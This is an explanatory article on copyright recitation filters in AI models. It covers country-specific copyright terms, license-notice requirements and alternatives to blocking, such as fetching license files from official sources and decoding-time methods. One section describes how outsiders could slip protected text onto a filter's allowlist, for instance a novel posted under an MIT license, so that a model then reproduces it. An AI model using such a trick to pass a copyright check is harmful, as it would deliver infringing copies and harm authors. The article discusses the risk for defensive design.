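Germany, like most of Europe, protects a work until the end of the 70th year after its author's death. The publisher S. Fischer sued Project Gutenberg there over 18 e-books by Heinrich Mann, Thomas Mann and Alfred Döblin, all in the public domain in the United States. According to Project Gutenberg's *Lawsuit is Settled*, Fischer demanded that the library remove the books, but the court ruled in 2018 that blocking access from Germany was enough.

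The Frankfurt Court of Appeal also found Project Gutenberg liable in April 2019. Henrich (2019), in *[DE] International online platform liable for copyright infringement*, reports that the court considered the site internationally oriented and that the site offered German-language works still under copyright in Germany. Project Gutenberg argued that German courts had no authority over it because it operated only in the United States. An AI company that sells subscriptions in Germany could hardly make the same argument.

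After the 2018 ruling, Project Gutenberg blocked German readers from its entire collection of more than 50,000 books because it feared further lawsuits, although fewer than one in 2,700 was in dispute. It lifted that block under a settlement in October 2021 and now has to block only books by the three authors until their German copyrights expire.

Heinrich Mann's copyright expired at the end of 2020 and Thomas Mann's at the end of 2025, while Döblin's will last until the end of 2027. Project Gutenberg's download page for Thomas Mann's *Der Tod in Venedig* (*Death in Venice*) says a court has barred downloads into Germany and gives the expected expiry date. An allowlist needs that date too, or it will keep blocking German readers from a book that has been out of copyright there since January 2026.

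A work can be free to copy in one country but still under copyright in another. Thomas Mann's *Doktor Faustus*, from 1947, is now free to copy in Germany but should remain under copyright in the United States until the end of 2042.

An allowlist could store a separate expiry date for each country and check where the user is. Checking location is difficult when requests come through another company's application, because the AI vendor may see only the location of that company's server. A simpler rule would admit a book only if it was published before 1931 and its author died before 1956, which satisfies both American and German law in 2026. This rule would wrongly deny American readers some books, such as Döblin's 1929 novel *Berlin Alexanderplatz*, which has been out of copyright in the United States since 2025. It could also admit books that are still under copyright in the few countries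 with longer terms.

### Permission that depends on a notice

An allowlist could record the right license and still let through a copy that the license doesn't permit. Anyone may copy a public-domain novel without naming its author, but anyone who copies a function from an MIT-licensed program must include its copyright notice and license, and anyone who copies text under the Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY) must give credit. Public-domain text and permissively licensed text therefore need separate lists.

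The programmers suing GitHub complain of this. According to Miller, their examples include "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. Jewitt, Li and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling by a Milan court that breaking the conditions of an older BSD license ended the permission retroactively and made commercial distribution an infringement.

Some short pieces of code are too ordinary to need a notice, but the filter can't identify them, so an allowlist should require the notice.

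The text of the GPL is easier to allow than code, because an exact copy already meets the condition for copying it. For code, the application would have to add the right notice to the answer.

Often there is no notice to add. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined datasets, models and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3. The full license text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8 percent of the models. Even among applications that used models with a proper license and notice, only 5.75 percent kept the notice.

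Ordinary software is more likely to include its licensing information. In the same audit, 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub had both a license text and a copyright notice of their own. An earlier study that the researchers cite found incomplete licensing in about 7 to 15 percent of packages from three major software libraries. An allowlist of open-source code would therefore have to leave out a substantial share of that code or risk releasing copies without the required notices.

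### Entries that someone adds on purpose

If outsiders can add entries, someone could use the list to get protected text past the filter. They might post a novel on GitHub under an MIT license and wait for a program that collects MIT-licensed files to find it. They could also publish a small program whose license file contains a few lines of permission followed by a short story. A vendor that automatically copied every new entry in ScanCode's database would depend on AboutCode to notice the story.

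There is no known case of an attacker getting a copyrighted text onto an allowlist, and no vendor documents a list that outsiders can change. The attacker would gain little personally, since anyone who can upload the exact text of a novel already has it. But other users could then get the novel from the model, and someone who wanted to embarrass the vendor or help a lawsuit could show that the filter let it through. Books3 shows that a false label can do the same damage even if the person who applied it never thought about filters.

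A closed list largely removes this risk. The vendor would take texts only from official sources and have a person review each one. New licenses and laws would reach the list later, but a delay of a few weeks would cause far fewer wrong blocks than having no list.

### How the risk differs by source

| Type of mistake | Standard software licenses | Official laws and court opinions | Open collections of books and code |
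|---|---|---|---|
| False label | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Common in some sources |
| Protected text inside | Very unlikely | Lyrics, publishers' notes, private standards | Likely in a large collection |
| Different status by country | Rare | Yes | Yes, especially for books |
| Notice or credit required | An exact copy is usually enough | Sometimes, as for British Acts | Usually for code and CC BY text |
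| Deliberate false entry | Very unlikely with review | Very unlikely | Possible wherever anyone can upload |

The risk is close to zero for standard licenses. One lawyer reading 20 a day could get through all 747 SPDX licenses in under eight weeks. License owners generally want people to copy the text and do not sell it, so even a mistaken entry would probably cost nobody any money.

Official laws carry a moderate risk as a group, though the US Code alone is nearly as safe as the licenses. Harvard's 6.7 million court opinions are too many for anyone to read, and some will contain long quotations from protected works. An opinion can clear only the passages it prints, such as a paragraph from a novel. *Campbell* is dangerous because it prints two whole songs.

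Open collections are much riskier. If a wrong block costs $1 and an infringing output costs $1,000, a vendor loses money once the error rate exceeds about 0.1 percent. In the 2023 audit, the best of the three sites had no support for 11 percent of its commercial labels. If careful checking removed 98 percent of those errors, about 0.2 percent would remain, still twice the limit. The comparison is rough because the audit counted datasets, not passages that a model might recite, and copying under an unsupported label doesn't always infringe. Project Gutenberg is safer than most open collections for American readers because its volunteers carry out checks.

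### Correcting a mistake at its source

A vendor can correct a bad allowlist entry once for all its users, while a filter with no allowlist will block the GPL again for the next developer who asks for it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found that the top 10 percent of datasets with no declared license accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model trained on such data acquired a definite license. Checking the most widely used sources first would therefore catch most of these cases.

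But when errors are concentrated in a few sources, each one can affect many works. A vendor that trusted the label on Books3 would have made a single mistake covering 197,000 books. If a model recited 1,000 of them and every copyright was registered in time, US statutory damages would normally start at $750,000 and could reach $150 million for willful infringement. By the time someone notices a bad entry, users may also have copies that nobody can take back.

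## What works without an allowlist?

Until vendors change their filters, the most reliable way for a developer to get the Apache license is to have the assistant copy the file from an official source instead of writing it from memory. Vendors could prevent many wrong blocks without an allowlist, for example by exempting text that the user supplied or by citing a match instead of blocking it.

### Why the vendors' advice doesn't help

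Google tells developers who get the RECITATION code to make the prompt "as unique as possible" and raise the temperature. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to rephrase their last message, try a different approach, or rewind the conversation to a point before the block. These steps may help someone whose original writing happened to resemble existing text, but they don't help someone who needs the GPL, which has only one correct wording.

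Raising the temperature also makes exact copying harder. Suppose the model in the earlier statute example, which gives each correct token a probability of 99.99 percent at a temperature of 1, has to copy the GPL's 8,000 or so tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, it would copy the whole license correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time. At 1, the highest setting in Google's guide, it would succeed only about 45 percent of the time.

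Claude Code automatically retries a request once if the filter stops the response before the model has finished its reasoning or started any text or tool call. This doesn't usually help with licenses, because a license would normally trigger the filter after the model has started writing it.

According to the reply to Chris Drake in *How to turn this off?*, Cursor's users can't switch the filter off either, because Cursor doesn't run it. They can choose another company's model, which may have a different filter but could still misquote the text.

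### Copying the file from its source

An assistant that can run commands can download a license and save it as LICENSE. The model writes only a short command containing a URL and a file name. The license goes from the server to the disk without passing through the model, so the filter has no recited text to match and the model cannot change the wording.

The user should ask the assistant to download the file rather than retype it. Some web tools return a page to the model instead of saving it, so the model would still have to write out the license, and the filter could block it again.

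A second source helps. In the GPL case that mccoyb reported, the GNU project's server rejected the download, but the standard SPDX list has the same license. GitHub also offers common licenses as templates when someone creates a repository. Debian and Ubuntu computers usually have the GPL and Apache 2.0 in /usr/share/common-licenses, so copying those doesn't require a network connection.

The assistant should then compare the saved file's hash with the original's. If they match, the files are identical. If they differ, a line-by-line comparison that ignores spacing shows whether any words have changed. In an MIT license, only the year and the owner's name should differ. The Apache license ends with a sample notice that has blanks for those details, which should stay as they are because the completed notice belongs in the code files.

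The same method works for other texts:

| Text | Where to copy it from | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software license | Its owner's website or the SPDX list | Name and version of the license |
| US federal statute | Office of the Law Revision Counsel | Date of the version |
| British Act | legislation.gov.uk | Any warning about missing amendments |
| Arabic text of the Quran | Tanzil | Credit and link to Tanzil |
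| IETF's fixed paragraph | RFC 8174 | That the list includes "NOT RECOMMENDED" |

Some people who write internet standards already avoid retyping the IETF's paragraph. They use kramdown-rfc, a program for writing these documents, which inserts the current wording when they type a one-line marker.

Copying a text from a file is better than having the model recite it, even without a filter. A model can drop a clause from a 35,000-character license, and few people would notice, because hardly anyone rereads familiar legal text. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for famous poems, it seldom refused, but its answers averaged only 0.675 out of 1 on a standard measure of overlap with the originals. Newer models may do better, but a downloaded file doesn't depend on what the model memorized. The model also writes only a few dozen tokens to download the file, instead of 8,000 to recite it.

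Application makers can have their software insert the text so the model doesn't have to generate it. A coding assistant could have a tool that takes a short name such as "Apache-2.0" and inserts the license from a stored file. An application that analyzes contracts could have the model identify the page and paragraph of a relevant clause, then copy the quotation from the contract. The model might still choose the wrong license or clause, but the wording would be exact.

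With this method, an assistant in a plain chat window can only link to the official page, and the user has to copy the text. An assistant with neither a network connection nor a local copy can't get the file. Other tasks, such as translating a Hebrew passage, have no file to copy. For text in a PDF, ordinary extraction software may be enough. Anthropic suggests one such program, pdftotext, for PDFs that are too large for Claude Code. The program might also have worked for the FDA files that Google's filter blocked, unless they were scanned images.

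### Exempting text that the user supplied

In *finishReason*, Daniel describes a legal assistant, built on a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that summarizes the contracts, leases, and police and court reports its users upload. In June 2026 he reported that the filter was cutting off its answers more and more often, with the code RECITATION. In one case the prompt contained about 256,000 tokens, and the filter stopped the answer after 347. Google returned a message that the output "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". The response also lacked a field that Daniel's software expected, so the software reported a formatting error instead of the block.

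Contracts and leases contain many standard clauses, so matches with other documents are expected. A tenant who uploads a lease probably doesn't own its wording, so it is hard to say whether every block was wrong. But the tenant already has the lease and gains no new copy when the assistant quotes a clause.

Another Gemini user seems to have had a stronger case. Halas reports in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* that the filter stopped Gemini from translating or modifying text from Halas's own website, and that every source Google cited was on that site. Halas asked how to identify as the owner. A reply said there was no way to bypass the check but suggested raising the temperature, adjusting the safety settings or retrying. Adjusting the safety settings probably wouldn't help, since Google reports safety blocks under a different code.

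*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* is about a Google service that answers questions from a developer's stored files. The developer had stored only their own documents, but the same prompt repeatedly ended in a RECITATION block. The prompt, the search tool and the model's reasoning account for all 770 tokens in the record, leaving none for an answer, although the developer thought the service had used enough tokens for a complete one. The record contains no citation, so it doesn't show what the filter matched.

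To exempt text the user supplied, the filter would hash its windows and ignore any match that also appeared there. Daniel's 256,000 tokens come to roughly a million characters. A Bloom filter for them with a false-positive rate of one in a million would take less than 4 megabytes, and the vendor could delete it when the conversation ended.

This exemption would let through pasted licenses, quotations from uploaded contracts and text copied from FDA files. Anthropic's filter may already have a similar exemption, given the one reported success with a pasted GPL. The exemption wouldn't help a developer who asks for the GPL by name. It might not help Halas either, because a translation doesn't repeat the words of the original.

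Users can also paste protected text, such as a song, but repeating it gives them only what they already have. The exemption would apply only to the pasted words. If the model added the next verse from memory, the filter would still check that verse.

The risk is greater when a tool supplies the text, since a search tool could fetch an article the user has never paid for. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that can read text in images. They used 50,000 pairings of a request with a protected passage already in the conversation. When asked to repeat passages without a copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 22 percent and Gemini 2.0 0.1 percent.

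Xu and colleagues conclude that 11 of the 12 models struggle to respect copyright. They don't limit themselves to strict legal analysis, and they treat repeating or translating a protected passage as infringement even if the user provided it. That rule is too broad for a tenant's lease but makes more sense for articles from the web, so a vendor could exempt text that users type or upload and keep checking text that a tool finds online.

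### Citing a match instead of blocking it

Copilot already does this when a user allows matches with public code, by adding references to the matching files. GitHub explains that for suggestions made as a developer types, the references go into a log when the developer accepts the suggestion. In the editor Visual Studio Code, each entry gives:

- the time
- the file, line and column where the code went
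- an extract of the code
- the address of each matching file
- the license of the matching code, or "unknown" if GitHub found none

In Copilot's chat, a line below the answer links to the matches.

These references are easy to miss. In JetBrains editors, developers have to open a general log file and search for "[Public Code References]", and by then they have already accepted the code. An entry without a license also deserves more attention than its label suggests, because code with no license is normally not free to copy.

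Citing every match instead of blocking it would eliminate wrong blocks, but it would also let protected text through. For code under the MIT license, a citation helps the developer find the notice that has to go with the code. It is little use for song lyrics, because a link to the song is not permission to copy it. Citation is therefore a better substitute for blocking when the match is code than when it is lyrics or a novel.

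A reference wouldn't guarantee that a license text is correct either, because many repositories contain the GPL and the link could lead to an altered copy. A link to the Free Software Foundation's official text would be better.

### Indexing only protected works

A vendor could index only works it knows to be protected, such as lyrics and novels provided by their publishers, instead of indexing everything public, as GitHub does with the code on its site. The filter can't match the GPL if the GPL isn't in the index.

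Microsoft's protected-text service, which focuses on lyrics, recipes and news, comes closest to this. An index like this can be small. At 1,500 characters per song, the 20,000 songs in the music publishers' second lawsuit against Anthropic would take up about 110 megabytes.

Some wrong blocks would remain because protected works often contain text anyone may copy. A programming manual may reprint the GPL in an appendix, and a newspaper may print a new law. The vendor would have to remove those passages from the index. It would also need fairly long matching windows, because a ten-word window can match the King James Version to the protected English Standard Version.

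Owners can make mistaken claims too. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings that rights holders have supplied. In 2018 Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, described how it had flagged public-domain recordings of works by Beethoven and other composers.

The main risk is an incomplete index. Copyright protects a work as soon as someone writes it down, even if the author never registers it. Xu and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a complete, current collection of protected works, because people constantly create new ones and old copyrights expire. Writers without a publisher to submit their work would be the most likely to lose the filter's protection.

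That gap may cost vendors less than it seems, since models seldom memorize rare texts and US owners who registered too late normally can't claim statutory damages. But neither point helps an author whose unregistered essay has spread widely enough for a model to memorize it.

This approach works poorly for code. Most public code is under copyright, including code that anyone may reuse under the MIT license. The vendor would have to index only code whose owners haven't permitted copying, and to identify that code it would rely on the same unreliable license labels as an allowlist of code.

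### Checking copyright status during the request

A vendor could also look up a work's status when someone asks for it. Liu and colleagues built an agent that does this in three steps:

1. The agent compares the prompt, the output or both with a collection of works. It has a small statistical model of each work, which predicts each word from the few before it. If one of these models finds a long enough passage very likely, the agent flags that work.
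2. It uses web services to check whether the work is protected. It can save the answer for a set time, so it doesn't have to search again for every request.
3. If the work is protected, the agent adds instructions and examples that lead the model to refuse a verbatim copy but still answer questions about the work. If the work is in the public domain, the model answers as usual.

With the agent, GPT-4o refused 100 percent of requests for protected books, up from 49 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 92 percent, up from 0. Liu and colleagues also report that the agent caused no additional refusals of public-domain texts. But it doesn't prevent refusals a model already makes, such as Claude 3 Haiku's many refusals of public-domain books. To prevent wrong blocks, a finding that a book is in the public domain would also have to override the recitation filter.

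The agent did worse with books that are protected in only some countries. Liu and colleagues tested 20 of them, and with the agent, all five commercial models refused every request. The researchers consider it debatable whether a model should provide these books. But when the copyright has expired in a reader's country, each refusal withholds a text they may legally copy. A status check needs to account for the reader's country.

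CopyGuard, a similar system by Xu and colleagues, first looks for the word "Copyright", the symbol © or "All Rights Reserved", and treats the text as protected if it finds any of them. Otherwise it searches the web to identify the text and check its status. With CopyGuard, all four commercial models refused every request to repeat a protected passage. The search runs while the model prepares its normal answer, so acceptable requests take no extra time. Risky ones need one more call to the model.

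That first test would misclassify the MIT license, which begins with a copyright notice and then gives permission to copy. A user who pasted in the license and asked the model to repeat it could get a refusal. Xu and colleagues found no mistaken refusals in sets of 80 requests involving non-copyrighted content. Finding none in 80 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7 percent. Those requests also wouldn't reveal this problem, because the MIT license is under copyright.

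*The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes a collection of text for training language models, uses a more detailed check. It tests whether a text was under copyright when it was created and, if so, whether it has since entered the public domain, for instance because the copyright expired or the owner gave it up. The GPL fails both tests because it is under copyright and the Free Software Foundation has not given that up. A status check also has to cover whether the owner permits copying, and under what conditions.

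Checking status this way could unblock old books, statutes and, with that additional question, licenses. It would also expose the vendor to errors on the websites it consults. If a site wrongly listed a novel as public domain, the filter would let the model reproduce it until the saved answer expired.

### Changing how the model writes

The last option is to make the model less likely to recite protected text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a strong model, whose training data may include protected works, with a smaller "safe model" trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

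At each step, the software blends the two models' probabilities for the next token:

blend ∝ safe^(λ/(1+λ)) × strong^(1/(1+λ))

When λ is 0, the blend is identical to the strong model. As λ increases, the blend moves toward the safe model. The software uses the smallest λ that keeps the blend within a set distance of the safe model.

The researchers measure that departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible token, the software divides the blend's probability by the safe model's and takes the logarithm of the result. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the blend's probability for that token. A divergence of 0 means the two give identical probabilities.

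Suppose the strong model has memorized a text and gives its next token a probability of 99.99 percent. To keep the example simple, assume there is only one other possible token and a limit of 0.5 per step, one of the settings the researchers tested:

| Safe model's probability for the original token | Blend's probability | Chance of 20 original tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 22 percent | Less than one in a trillion |
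| 50 percent | 95 percent | 37 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.8 percent |

The first row could represent a protected novel that the safe model has never seen, and the last a short license that both models know well. Anchored Decoding could therefore let through some free texts without an allowlist, because the safe model's training data would include them. But if the safe model knows a license only moderately well, as in the middle row, the blend will probably make mistakes within a few sentences.

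In the full method, the software saves any unused part of the limit for later steps. It also starts with a smaller allowance if the strong model assigns much higher probability to parts of the prompt than the safe model does, which suggests that the strong model has memorized the source. He and colleagues added the smaller starting allowance because copying in their tests tended to begin early in the output.

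They tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 protected novels. Their method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one. They also checked the quality of the writing, and the accuracy of biographies that the models generated. The table gives the results at this level of protection for one pair, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a safe model with 1.8 billion:

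| Method | Fluency, out of 5 | Biographical claims supported by sources |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 3.0 | 9% |
| Memorization-free decoding | 3.2 | 37% |
| TokenSwap, the best rival method | 3.8 | 44% |
| Anchored Decoding | 4.0 | 53% |

For this pair, Anchored Decoding was only about 1.1 times slower than the strong model alone, because the second model is so small.

The method limits divergence from the safe model but doesn't guarantee that the output is lawful. Even openly licensed training data can contain protected quotations. The method can also suppress rare facts that anyone may use, because the safe model doesn't know them. He and colleagues did not consider protected text that the user puts in the prompt.

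If a vendor replaced its recitation filter with this method, that filter's blocks would stop, but some users would receive altered text without warning. Such text can be convincing. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the opening of the first Harry Potter book while using memorization-free decoding, the model began with almost the right sentence, then drifted into an invented description of the family. Such changes may be acceptable in a novel the user has no right to copy, but not in a statute.
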